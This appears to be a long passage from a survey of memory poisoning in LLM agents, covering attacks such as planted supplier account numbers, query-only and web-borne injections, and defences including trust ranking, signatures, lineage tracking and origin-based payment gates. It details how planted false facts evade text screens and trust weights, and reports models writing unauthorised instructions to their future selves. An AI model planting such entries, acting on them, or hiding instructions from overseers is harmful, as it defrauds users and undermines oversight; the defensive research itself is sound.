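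With one check, the rule led agents to the critical record in 43.7% of episodes, not far above the 33% expected from picking one of the three limits at random. The rule prompts agents to check a limit but doesn't identify which limit is out of date. It also wouldn't apply to the Arden entry, which states an account number and doesn't forbid anything.

Nakayashiki wrote the scenarios, and their design made the failure easy to produce and the rule easy to satisfy. The outdated warning always concerned the most tempting action, the store held only six memories, and one request was always enough to find the correction. In a real store, most warnings may still be valid, and it may often be sensible to check the evidence for the current plan. The experiments show that a model can badly misuse a small number of checks, but they don't show how often this happens in real use.

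### Telling an agent which entry to check

If a designer knows which entry matters, a note in the memory could direct the agent to it. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026) compared ways of writing such a note when the agent could make only one check. Some notes gave only the entry's identifier. Others gave a reason for the check, directing the agent to a record that could overturn a plan it was not pursuing.

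Across six models, the agents checked the intended memory in 1.7% of episodes with no note, 56.2% when a note gave the identifier and 91.2% when it gave the reason. Results differed sharply between models. The three GPT-5.6 models followed both kinds of note every time, while Claude Opus 5 followed the note in none of 40 episodes when it gave the identifier and in all 40 when it gave the reason. On nine other models, giving the reason raised the rate only 7.2 percentage points above giving the identifier, a difference that might have been due to chance.

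Giving both the reason and the identifier reduced Opus 5's rate from 40 of 40 to 2 of 40, although it ought to be the safest choice. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, reacted the same way. On 72 further model-written scenarios, adding the identifier lowered the rate by 41.3 points for Opus 5 and 82.3 points for Fable 5.1, but made little difference to GPT-6 Astra. Nakayashiki does not claim to know why.

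When the note gave the right reason but the identifier of a different memory, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the identifier and checked the wrong memory in all 40 episodes. Anyone able to write such notes could therefore steer the model's checks away from a false entry.

For important entries, it seems better to have ordinary software open the source and show the model the result. Software can also track what has changed. *MemTrace* (2026), a memory for coding agents, ties stored evidence to particular files. In one case, it invalidated 15 pieces of evidence because a test file had been edited, and a later test run showed whether the code still worked. Such a system can focus its checks on entries whose sources have changed, though it can't detect changes in sources it doesn't monitor.

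### Deciding which entries deserve a check

An entry may need checking before one action but not before another. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a delivery address stored sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably use it unchecked to send printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The entry's age, source and apparent reliability are the same in both cases, so no score based on the entry alone could distinguish them.

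They also distinguish the entries that a search returns from those that an action depends on, and from those whose errors would be serious. When the assistant pays Arden, a search might return the sales contact, the payment terms and the account number. The payment does not depend on the contact. A mistake in the terms might make the payment a few days early, but a mistake in the account number could lose the whole sum, so the assistant should check the account number first.

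A check is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the stored account is wrong, in which case the firm loses the full invoice. Declining to pay and leaving the matter to a person costs €100 in delay and staff time. A check costs €10 and gives the right answer 95% of the time. If p is the chance that the entry is wrong and r is the reliability of the check, the chance that the entry is wrong even after the check confirms it is:

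p(1 − r) / [(1 − p)r + p(1 − r)]

With these invented figures, that comes to about 0.28%. Comparing the expected costs gives three ranges:

| Invoice | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about €410 | Pay without checking |
| About €410 to €32,000 | Check, then pay if the check confirms the account |
| Above about €32,000 | Leave it to a person without making this check |

In the last range, which covers the largest payments, spending €10 on the check would be a waste because the assistant would decline whatever the check found. For a €40,000 invoice, even the 0.28% chance of error that remains when the check finds no problem means an expected loss of about €110, more than the €100 cost of declining. A more reliable check, such as calling Arden on a number the firm already had, could make checking worthwhile again.

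Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, a program that reviews an agent's proposed actions. They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of everyday phone tasks. An agent that acted without checks took harmful actions in 66.7% of scored cases. An agent that checked everything still did so in 23.7%, because some checks were unreliable and some facts had no check. AMV-Guard allowed no harmful actions, partly because it let the agent act in only 44.2% of cases. Its checks cost 33.9% less than those of a simpler policy with the same information.

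A simplified version did less well on AppWorld, a simulation of common apps. It reduced harmful actions from 19.0% to 7.9%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 35.5% to 28.0%. Someone also has to specify for such a system how harmful each kind of mistake would be, and a simulation leaves out losses such as a supplier's trust.

AMV-Guard's estimate of how likely an entry is to be wrong is another weak point. The estimate depends partly on the entry's age, its source and whether other entries agree with it, and a convincing forgery could appear reliable on all three. If the forged Arden email lowered the estimate from 5% to 0.5%, the assistant in the example would pay invoices of up to about €3,250 without checking, instead of €410.

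## How planted entries get into memory, and why screening their text misses them

An outsider sent the forged Arden email to the shared invoices mailbox without having to break into the firm's systems. The assistant saved the account number from it just as it would have saved one from a genuine email. Some other attacks need far more access, so fewer people could carry them out.

### How much access an outsider needs

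The most demanding attacks, such as AgentPoison (2024), require permission to write to the memory store. According to Lin and colleagues, AgentPoison succeeded more than 80% of the time with planted entries making up less than 0.1% of the store. Someone who can edit a firm's database could probably do more damage in other ways, so the result matters most for stores that many people can add to, such as a shared knowledge base.

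An attacker can also plant harmful records just by asking the agent questions, as *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) shows with an attack called MINJA. MINJA remained effective when the researchers changed the embedding model, added noise to the search, or used a memory that already held 100 genuine records and the entries from an earlier attack. But such an attacker can harm other users only if the agent shares one memory among them, so giving each user a separate memory largely prevents this harm.

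Separate memories don't help when the user's own agent reads the outsider's text. In the eTAMP attack described by Lin and colleagues, the outsider never contacts the agent but influences a web page that the agent visits during its normal work. The Arden email is an attack of this kind, and almost anyone could send such an email.

A planted entry can also be a procedure. In MemoryGraft, the planted entries look like records of successful tasks, and the agent reuses their methods when it gets a similar task. A purchasing assistant could learn to skip a confirmation call this way, without storing any false facts about a supplier.

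### From storage to action

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage of an attack that uses documents and web pages to plant invented facts about the user in a model's memory. They tested six models. Some facts were meant to change what the assistant says, such as which brand it recommends, and others to change what an agent does with its tools. When the models managed their own memories, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the entries aimed at conversation and 91.5% of those aimed at actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%.

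After an entry was in the store, a separate memory manager selected it for 90–98% of later requests on a related subject, but for only 3–18% of unrelated ones. Agents that had the entry in front of them during a related task acted on it 60–89% of the time. None of these percentages is the chance that an attack works, because an attack has to get through every stage:

P(acted on) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

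For entries aimed at actions, multiplying the average rates gives about 4% for Sonnet 4.6 (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60) and about 67% for DeepSeek V4-Pro (0.885 × 0.95 × 0.80). These figures are approximate, because the entries a model stores most readily may also be the ones it follows most readily. They are still close to the combined rates that Pulipaka and colleagues report, which ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% for actions on related requests and never exceeded 5% on unrelated ones.

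*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that fails more often at retrieval. The outsider has one conversation with the agent and full access to the underlying model. Full access is realistic for an openly published model but not for GPT or Claude. When the search returned the planted entry, the agent gave the outsider's chosen answer 76.6% of the time. But the search returned it for only 46.5% of questions on the target topic, so the attack succeeded for 35.6% of questions overall. The retrieval rate also fell with use, from 61.4% for the first question on a topic to 35.4% over the first fifty. With a different memory system, MemGPT, the overall success rate was 18.1%.

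In *MemoryDojo* (November 2026), Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues followed planted instructions through longer stretches of work. They placed an instruction in the result of one tool call, then had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna carry on with ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking or Slack. The table shows the results for five memory systems when the researchers had not tuned the instruction to the system.

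| Memory system | Runs that stored it | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that followed it | Runs with at least one later task affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Four of the systems stored the instruction nearly every time, but their later behaviour differed widely. In one banking run, Graphiti saved the planted text word for word, but its search returns facts about relationships between entities, and those facts didn't include the instruction. Tuning the text to each memory system raised the share of later tasks in which the agent followed the instruction to between 9.3% and 46.3%.

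These agents started with empty memories, which probably makes the attacks look more effective than they would be against an agent that has been in use for a long time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, a 2026 paper, had predicted that genuine memories on the same subject would crowd out planted ones. Yang and colleagues tested a similar idea by first loading about 50 ordinary conversations into memory, on tasks that mixed all four areas. The agents then followed the planted instruction in between 0% (Letta) and 5.3% (Memora) of later tasks. However, 45.2% of Memora's runs still included at least one affected task, and a single affected supplier payment may be enough to cause harm.

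### Why published success rates are not comparable

Memora's result can be reported as either 5% or 45%, depending on whether one counts tasks or runs. The names of measures can also mislead. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, MPBench, whose "attack success rate" counts entries that the agent stored, whether or not it ever used them.

| Work | "Attack success rate" | "Retrieval success rate" |
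|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Share of planted entries that the agent stored | Share of stored entries that the agent later acted on |
| Yang and colleagues | Share of runs in which the instruction took effect in the session where it arrived | Share of later tasks for which the search returned it |
| Tian and colleagues | Share of questions that got the outsider's answer, either overall or only when the search returned the entry | Share of questions for which the search returned the entry |

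Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent with the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored an average of 34.3% of planted entries and acted on 17.4% of those it stored. Hermes-Agent stored 66.7% and acted on 64.7% of those. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives the share of planted entries that were both stored and acted on, which is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes-Agent. The relative gap is much wider than for either rate alone.

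Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw used the same model, so the difference between them comes from the software around it. Hermes-Agent saves material more freely and copies its memory into the prompt at the start of each session, which helps it remember useful information but also exposes it to planted entries. In the OpenClaw setup that Dash and colleagues describe, the model sees stored entries only if it searches for them.

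Even studies that define their measures the same way may differ in the models they use, how closely the follow-up requests relate to the planted subject, or how much effort went into the attack. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more informative than comparisons between studies.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant entries in real assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

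All 31 were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Some of the prompts concerned health or financial advice, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that marketers can add to a website.

The report counts attempts but does not establish how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. Microsoft notes that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

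Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks on the public websites of AI assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted entry in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these are not typical success rates, but they show that the weakness exists in finished products.

An agent's own model can also write text of this kind. According to *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into their own summaries.

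### Why a false fact passes the screen

Microsoft advises security teams to search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". This search can find promotional prompts because they contain commands. More elaborate screening programs also look for commands, and for text meant to imitate a system message or extract passwords.

Detectors that screen an entry's text perform worse when a planted entry reads like ordinary information. Of the four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested, PromptArmor did best overall, catching 84.4% of attacks with recognisable patterns but only 42.5% of those written as plausible facts or records of past work. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its score on the plausible entries from 18.3% to 46.7%, but also raised the share of harmless texts it flagged from 0.3% to 5.3%.

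Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested the extreme case, in which the planted entry is a plain false statement. In one example, a user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted entry records a short exchange in which the assistant says there are 15. A language model wrote three such entries for each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a standard memory test. These 360 entries made up about 1.2% of the store and reduced the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%.

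The memory system was Aegis, made by Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis screens each entry in four stages before saving it. It checks the format, looks for passwords and personal data, applies rules for spotting injected instructions, and in some cases has a language model judge the entry. The screen caught 83.2% of a standard set of instructions hidden in tool results, but none of the 360 false facts. It also wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that other researchers had chosen for their alarming words.

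A hidden instruction differs from normal content in its form, for example by addressing the model and telling it to disregard earlier orders. But if a user has 20 playlists, the false entry "You have 15 playlists" has the same form as the true one. A screen could reject it only if it already had the correct number to compare it with. A better classifier, or a person, would have the same problem if given only the sentence.

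A breakdown of the screen's successes supports this explanation. The stage that looks for passwords and personal data accounted for 62 of the 83.2 percentage points, because many of the hidden instructions contained strings that resembled login details. The rules for spotting injected instructions added nothing on that set. Even this strong result therefore depended on features that other attacks may lack.

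PromptArmor's 42.5% probably differs from the score of zero because the entries it was tested on were easier to recognise. One example from Dash and colleagues tells people to re-enter their Wi-Fi password at an unfamiliar web address, which a screening model can flag as suspicious.

Designers can also instruct the model not to form memories from outside content that tries to plant them. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a carefully refined instruction cut GPT-5.4's storage of planted entries aimed at conversation from 99.4% to zero, while models still saved what users directly asked them to save. The instruction was less reliable elsewhere. For example, Kimi-K2.6's storage fell to 6.2% but rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the instruction.

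### Ranking untrusted sources lower

Since the text gives so little away, Aegis also considers where each entry came from. It gives conversations with the user a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted material, such as web pages and tool results, a value of zero. When it searches, it adds trust to similarity. With the settings that Karunanidhi's company shipped, and leaving out some smaller terms, the score was:

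score = 0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust

The trusted entry starts with an advantage of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. An untrusted entry can overcome that if its similarity to the question is higher by 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi's false entries scored 0.32 higher on similarity to the questions than the genuine evidence did, so the ranking had almost no effect. Accuracy was 31.7% with it and 30.0% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

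Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust to 0.35 and lowered the weight on similarity to 0.45. An untrusted entry now needed a lead of 0.544 in similarity to outrank a trusted one, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. But the heavier weight on trust also counts against untrusted entries that are true, and Karunanidhi tested that effect with two more versions of the store.

| What the untrusted entries contained | Accuracy without trust ranking | Accuracy with the heavier weight |
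|---|---|---|
| Only false facts | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False facts and many harmless entries that answered none of the questions | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The genuine answers, with no false facts in the store | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% figure makes the result look better than it is, because the ranking also removed harmless entries that had been taking up space in the search results. In the last version, the search did not return the genuine evidence for any of the 120 questions.

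This is because an untrusted entry can score at most 0.45, even if it matches the question perfectly. A trusted entry reaches that score with a similarity of about 0.46, and a store full of conversations on related subjects has many trusted entries at least that similar. Once they fill the 15 places in the search results, no untrusted entry can get in. The heavier weight therefore protects the memory mainly by excluding untrusted entries, although false entries still made up 8.8% of the results in the original test.

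A purchasing assistant would miss a lot of supplier news this way, because most of it arrives by email. Suppose the finance department entered account 4471, so the assistant trusts that entry, while Arden's genuine notice about account 8820 arrives as an untrusted email. With a similarity of 0.80, the old entry scores 0.605, which the new one can never match. An outsider could exploit this without writing anything false, by arranging for true information to arrive through an untrusted channel so that the assistant cannot find it.

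Karunanidhi points out that the failure is fairly safe, since 96.2% of the answers in the last test said the information was not in memory. The failure would not be safe for Arden, because the old account number would still be in the store with a high score, and the assistant would pay the closed account instead of asking for help.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because any penalty large enough to stop a well-worded false entry would also suppress true ones. The argument is persuasive, but the experiment covered only two settings, one embedding model and one product. The false entries were also about as crude as possible, so a determined outsider would probably do more damage.

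Karunanidhi proposes, but has not tested, a limit on how many search results can be untrusted entries. The limit would have to be strict. In the undefended test, false entries took up 20% of the results, or three of 15, so a limit of three would have let them all in. A limit of one would still allow the search to return Arden's genuine notice, but it could also let in a forgery, and the model would still have to choose which account to rely on. It would be safer to combine the limit with restrictions on what an untrusted entry can authorise.

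### Comparing related memories

A-MemGuard instead compares what several related memories imply for the current task and treats one that disagrees with the rest as suspect. This could catch a false claim with innocent wording, because the evidence against it comes from other entries.

In the experiments by Pan and colleagues described earlier, A-MemGuard helped a good deal against a misleading order of experiences but little against a biased selection of them. Those experiments used only genuine experiences, so they provide little evidence of how well the method detects planted facts. They do show one of its limits, since its comparisons can use only what is still in the store.

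Comparing entries for agreement also requires enough independent entries on the same subject. A user may mention a detail such as their number of playlists only once, and Karunanidhi planted three false entries for each question, so the false version could easily outnumber the true one. One message from an outsider may be enough. Yang and colleagues found that planted instructions spread into newly written entries in all five memory systems. With A-MEM, about 40% of the searches that returned the planted content included at least one of these later copies. Agreement among entries means little if they all derive from the same email, and a system can discover that only if it has recorded what each entry was derived from.

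Comparison can also make true information look suspect, such as Arden's first notice of a genuine change of bank. A forged notice would look the same at that point, so the assistant should check with the finance department before paying when it finds such a disagreement.

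## Authenticating entries and limiting the actions they can authorise

Cryptography can show who wrote a memory entry and that nobody has changed it since, which the entry's text alone can't, but it can't show that the contents, such as an account number, are correct. Archivists distinguished authenticity from accuracy long before AI agents had memories.

### An authentic record can be wrong

Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity*, calls a record reliable if people can treat it as the fact it stands for. For example, an official who sees a properly issued certificate of citizenship can take its holder to be a citizen. A record is authentic if it is the document it claims to be and nobody has altered or replaced it since its creation. Proving that a record is authentic does not make it more reliable than it was when it was created.

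A record's reliability depends on how complete its form is, usually whether it has a date and a signature, and on how strictly an office controls its creation. Duranti compares two versions of a manager's memo. In one, the manager signs the memo and the records office routes it to the employee. In the other, the manager emails it straight to the employee with no further controls. Both are originals, but the employee can act on the routed memo and should verify the emailed one. Duranti adds that sealing or time-stamping such an uncontrolled message makes it authentic but not reliable.

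Likewise, if the assistant signs the Arden entry when storing it, a valid signature in July shows that the assistant wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it, but not that Arden sent the email. Even Arden's own digital signature would leave the account number in doubt, because an honest sales representative can sign an email that gives the wrong one. Duranti's users need to know that the writer was competent to make the record, had a duty or a direct interest in getting it right, and wrote it soon after the event. Arden's accounts office would meet these conditions, but the sales representative probably would not.

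A new record can make up for this in a way that storing the email more securely can't. In Roman towns, officials copied private agreements into public registers, and the official procedure could make the copies more reliable than the originals. Similarly, when a finance clerk phones Arden, confirms the account and enters it in the supplier register, the new entry can be more reliable than the email.

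Between 1999 and 2002, the international research project InterPARES studied how to keep electronic records authentic over long periods. Its *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) sets out one group of requirements for records before an archive takes custody of them and another for the copies the archive makes afterwards. Both sets are meant to protect a record's identity (who made it, when, and in the course of what business) and its integrity (that it is complete and unaltered). InterPARES also warns that a system's controls work only within that system. The firm's mailbox may protect the March email well, but an entry in the assistant's memory is outside the mailbox and needs its own evidence of identity and integrity.

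ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, lists four qualities of a sound record: authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. The assistant's signature on the Arden entry establishes integrity from the moment of signing, but it only partly establishes authenticity because it identifies the assistant and not the sender of the email. Usability, which means that people can find and understand the record, depends on the search and on the link to the email. Reliability has to come from something other than the signature, the search or the link.

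### Codes, signatures and hash chains

The usual ways of protecting an entry rely on a hash function, which computes a text's fingerprint, or hash. The function is designed to make it impractical to find another text with the same hash. A hash alone gives little protection in a memory store, because anyone who can change an entry can also replace its hash.

A message authentication code adds a secret key. When the assistant writes an entry, software combines the entry with the key and stores the resulting code beside it. HMAC is a common method:

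code = HMAC(key, entry)

The software can store each memory entry with a code calculated from the entry and a secret key. When the assistant reads the entry, the software recalculates the code and compares it with the stored one. A mismatch shows that the entry or its code has changed. But the same key both makes and checks the codes, so any program that holds the key can forge an entry, and a valid code does not show which program wrote it.

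With a digital signature, the writer signs an entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The finance department could sign the supplier accounts it enters, and the assistant could confirm where they came from without being able to forge the department's signature. This works only if the assistant can't access the private key and nobody can put a false public key in the list the assistant uses for checking.

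The signature also has to cover the entry's number, writer, source and dates. Otherwise someone could change the source from "unconfirmed email" to "finance department" and the signature would still be valid.

Checking entries one by one doesn't reveal that one is missing. The signature on the 4471 entry stays valid after Arden changes banks, so someone with access to the store could delete the newer entry for 8820 and leave every remaining signature intact. A hash chain can expose the deletion. Each new hash covers the previous hash joined to the next entry:

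hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Changing, removing or reordering an earlier entry alters every later hash. An attacker who controls the whole chain could recalculate it or cut off its end, so the firm must keep a copy of the latest hash where the attacker cannot change it. A Merkle log arranges the hashes as a tree, so software needs only about 17 of them to confirm that an entry belongs to a log of 100,000 entries. *MutMem* (2026), which describes another cryptographically protected memory, counts signatures and tamper-evident logs as prior art.

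Amazon Web Services' guidance page *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* advises developers to store an HMAC with each sensitive entry, recompute it when reading the entry, and treat a mismatch as evidence of alteration. Amazon's key management service can generate the HMACs, so the key need not be kept in the memory store. According to the page, the history kept by Amazon's memory product is not enough, because it would miss a record changed outside the normal process.

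The advice is sound, but AWS also lists detecting poisoning attempts among its benefits, which is true only of attempts that tamper with the store. The forged Arden email came in through the mailbox, so the assistant's software would compute a valid code for the resulting entry in March and confirm it in July.

### Carrying distrust through derived entries

An entry with a valid signature can still be false, so some designs also limit what an entry may authorise according to its origin. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that signs every entry, keeps a Merkle log, and records which earlier entries influenced each new one. The system examines this ancestry before the agent takes a sensitive action such as a bank transfer. Signing and checking add less than a millisecond, even with eight entries to check.

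MemLineage grades entries from 0 to 3: trusted, derived from trusted material, derived from untrusted material, and external. Each link between a parent entry and a derived one has a weight, w, for how strongly the parent influenced the result. A derived entry c takes the worst grade among the parents p whose weight exceeds a threshold, τ:

grade(c) = max { grade(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

The Arden email is external, so it has grade 3, and the account entry inherits that grade. When the nightly clean-up merges the entry with payment terms from the signed contract (grade 0) into the supplier profile, the profile also gets grade 3, provided the link from the account entry is strong enough.

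Before a payment, a gate checks where each important detail came from. A policy might accept the recipient's account from a trusted bill or a new user request, but not from an email. If the account fails this check, the gate can refuse the payment, ask a person, remove the untrusted material and let the agent try again, or substitute a value from a trusted record. For example, if the supplier register already held 8820, the gate could replace 4471 with that number.

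Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage on three scripted attacks without a live model. In the first, a writer without a registered key planted an entry. In the second, a poisoned record of past experience entered the store under the agent's own signature. In the third, the agent summarised an outsider's text and signed the summary. All three attacks succeeded without a defence. Signatures and a log stopped only the unregistered writer, while MemLineage stopped all three attacks. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but because the scripts were fixed, they give little indication of how well it would stop an attacker who adapts.

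Some smaller tests used live models. An agent running on gpt-5.3-codex summarised a hostile document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. It took the harmful action in five of 20 trials with no defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage, though with so few trials the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%. In six banking tasks with a deliberately gullible agent, the attack succeeded every time without a defence and never with MemLineage. The agent completed only two of the six original tasks when the bad payments were refused, and four when trusted values were substituted.

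This protection depends on the weights. Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust reaches the end of a chain of entries if every link stays above the threshold. Suppose a language model estimates the first link's weight at 0.9 and each later link's at 0.7 times the one before. The fifth link's weight is then 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. If the threshold is 0.3, that link does not count, and if the entry has no other strong parent, MemLineage labels it trusted and the gate allows the payment. A profile that the assistant rewrites every night could reach its fifth link within a week.

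A lower threshold is therefore safer. The crudest setting gives every entry in the model's context a weight of 1, so distrust never fades, but it also marks as untrusted many entries that the outside material did not influence.

### Deciding by origin alone

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, objects to any defence that an attacker can evade by changing how an entry looks. Louck calls this laundering and describes three forms: the agent may paraphrase an outsider's text as its own note, a trusted tool may repeat that text, or the outsider may plant several copies that seem to confirm one another.

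Louck's system, TMA-NM, labels each entry by the channel through which it arrived. Entries from a user or a trusted tool can justify an action, and the agent's own notes can inform an answer. Material from any other outside source can't justify an action by itself. Whatever the agent or a tool makes from untrusted material inherits the untrusted label, however harmless the new text looks. Before a consequential action, the system applies this rule:

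1. Identify the value that matters, such as the account to pay.
2. Find the retrieved untrusted entries that favour this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted sources that support the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
4. Look for a fresh user approval of this exact action. If there is one, use it up and allow the action.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

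The table applies the rule to a payment into account 4471.

| What the firm has | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the email | Refused unless a user approves this payment |
| The email and the supplier register | Refused unless a user approves this payment |
| The email, the register and a separate confirmation from the bank | Allowed |
| An entry that the finance department typed in before Arden moved to 8820 | Allowed, and the money goes to the closed account |

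The last row shows a stale entry from a good source. Xiong and colleagues handle this case by separately checking whether the entry is still within its period of validity.

The second row is odd because the rule, read literally, would let the assistant pay based on the register alone if there were no email, but would require a second source if there were a matching one. An outsider could send Arden's correct account number to the mailbox just to trigger approval requests, and people who see too many of those tend to stop reading them.

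An approval covers one tool, one account and one amount, and becomes invalid if any of them changes before the payment goes out. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a similar kind of approval cannot be used twice if the system keeps a growing record of used approvals. The proof assumes that whoever issues the approvals is honest.

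The label must also come from the channel, not the text. One of the simpler defences that *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) uses for comparison lets risky text through if it contains a phrase such as "user-confirmed", which an outsider can type. When Louck planted entries with forged labels such as "[Finance-verified]", 12.9% of the attacks got past a language model that screened for malicious text, while none got past TMA-NM.

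### Tests of laundering

Louck compared five defences on eight models from six developers, with scenarios that included payments, purchases, settings changes and data transfers. Each model faced 24 trials of a direct attack and 24 of each form of laundering. The table shows how often the attacker's action went through. The last column covers legitimate actions that relied on outside information with no trusted support.

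| Defence | Direct attacks | Laundering | Unsupported legitimate actions allowed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Following derivation links | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Access rules that assume memory is clean | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scoring the content stopped every direct attack, but after laundering it worked no better than having no defence. Louck also tested a language model as the judge at different levels of strictness. When it allowed every legitimate action, it also allowed 25.9% of the laundering attacks, and it could stop all the attacks only by blocking every action.

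TMA-NM's result of zero successful attacks mainly confirms that the software applies its rule, because the rule forbids exactly what the test counts as a successful attack. The results for legitimate actions are more informative. All five defences allowed every legitimate action that had enough trusted support. TMA-NM required a user's approval for the rest, and would require it before acting on Arden's genuine notice about account 8820. Louck did not measure how often a firm has two independent trusted sources for a routine payment.

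The labels also survived in Mem0, which rewrites entries as it stores them. TMA-NM keeps its record of origins outside the store, where Mem0 can't alter it. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 trials without a defence and in none with TMA-NM.

### The three theorems

Louck supports the design with three theorems about a small formal model of an agent's memory. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it requires two independent trusted sources. A program called a model checker checks every situation that the agent and an attacker could create in the model.

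The first theorem is that a gate can always be bypassed if it decides from an entry's content or from a derivation link that rewriting can erase. The checker found a bypass in which an untrusted entry is stored, paraphrased and then acted on. The second theorem is that the system must record an entry's origin when the entry is written, because the model is unsafe without that record. The third covers TMA-NM's own rule. The checker examined all 3,270 reachable states under this rule and found none in which an untrusted entry caused an action without proper release.

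A real memory has far more than three slots. Louck therefore had the checker start from every state that meets the safety condition, including ones the agent could never reach, and confirm that no single step breaks it. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions. The argument seems convincing because none of the steps depends on the memory's size, but the proof isn't fully machine-checked.

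All three theorems assume that the system labels each origin correctly, and this is the assumption most likely to fail in a real firm. Suppose an employee pastes the forged email into a chat with the assistant. If the software treats everything in the chat box as coming from the user, account 4471 becomes trusted, and the rule allows the payment at step 2.

### What each approach can say against the other

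Louck's main criticism of MemLineage is that its links can fail. An attacker might trick the language model that estimates the links' weights into scoring them all low, and MemLineage would then treat the entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this and show two similar failures. In one, the agent saves a note without recording its parent. In the other, an untrusted parent's weight falls below the threshold. Stricter settings stopped all the failures they tested, but one of them, which refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent, also blocked a harmless reminder that a user had stored directly.

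The 47% figure can fairly be questioned because Louck tested a simplified version of MemLineage's rule and assumed that paraphrasing erases the link to the original. In MemLineage's crudest setting, software records every entry that was in the context when the agent wrote its note, and rewording the note cannot remove that record. MemLineage can also ask a user or substitute a trusted value, although Louck writes that it gives legitimate outside information no way to justify an action.

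TMA-NM needs derivation records. Without a record that the email went into the profile, it can't pass distrust from one to the other. It gives each result the worst label among its inputs, which is close to MemLineage's crudest setting with no threshold. Louck accepts that a lineage system would be a version of TMA-NM if rewriting couldn't remove its origin labels. The practical disagreement is over whether distrust should ever fade, and for bank details it probably shouldn't.

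That need not stop the agent from working if the gate checks each detail separately. Ouyang and Hou tried 13 legitimate tasks in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together. With a gate that refused any sensitive action when untrusted material was present, the agent completed none of them. With a gate that checked individual details, it completed nine, and the gate still blocked every value that the attacker supplied. For Arden, an untrusted note about delivery times would not block a payment to an account from the register.

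### Confirming a value before the agent can read it

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and keeps untrusted memory out of the main model's context. A second model with no access to tools searches the untrusted entries, and the main model receives only a placeholder for the result. To pay Arden, the assistant would submit a payment with the placeholder in place of the account number. A confirmation screen would then show the finance clerk the exact number, its source and the original request. If the clerk accepts, PerMIT saves a trusted copy of the number for use with the payment tool. It also treats pasted text as untrusted, which would stop the forged email in the chat box.

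Jiang and colleagues prove two properties for runs of any length and check the proofs in Lean. First, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or confirmed for that tool. Second, if two runs have the same user input, displays and decisions, and meet certain other matching conditions, the agent behaves identically in both, even if their untrusted memory differs. An outsider can therefore influence the agent only through something that the system displays and records.

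The proofs assume that a clerk who accepts account 4471 means to pay it, but a clerk deceived by the forged email would accept it too. If a language model makes the decision instead, the proofs don't guarantee that it decides correctly. They also don't show that a product's software matches the formal model.

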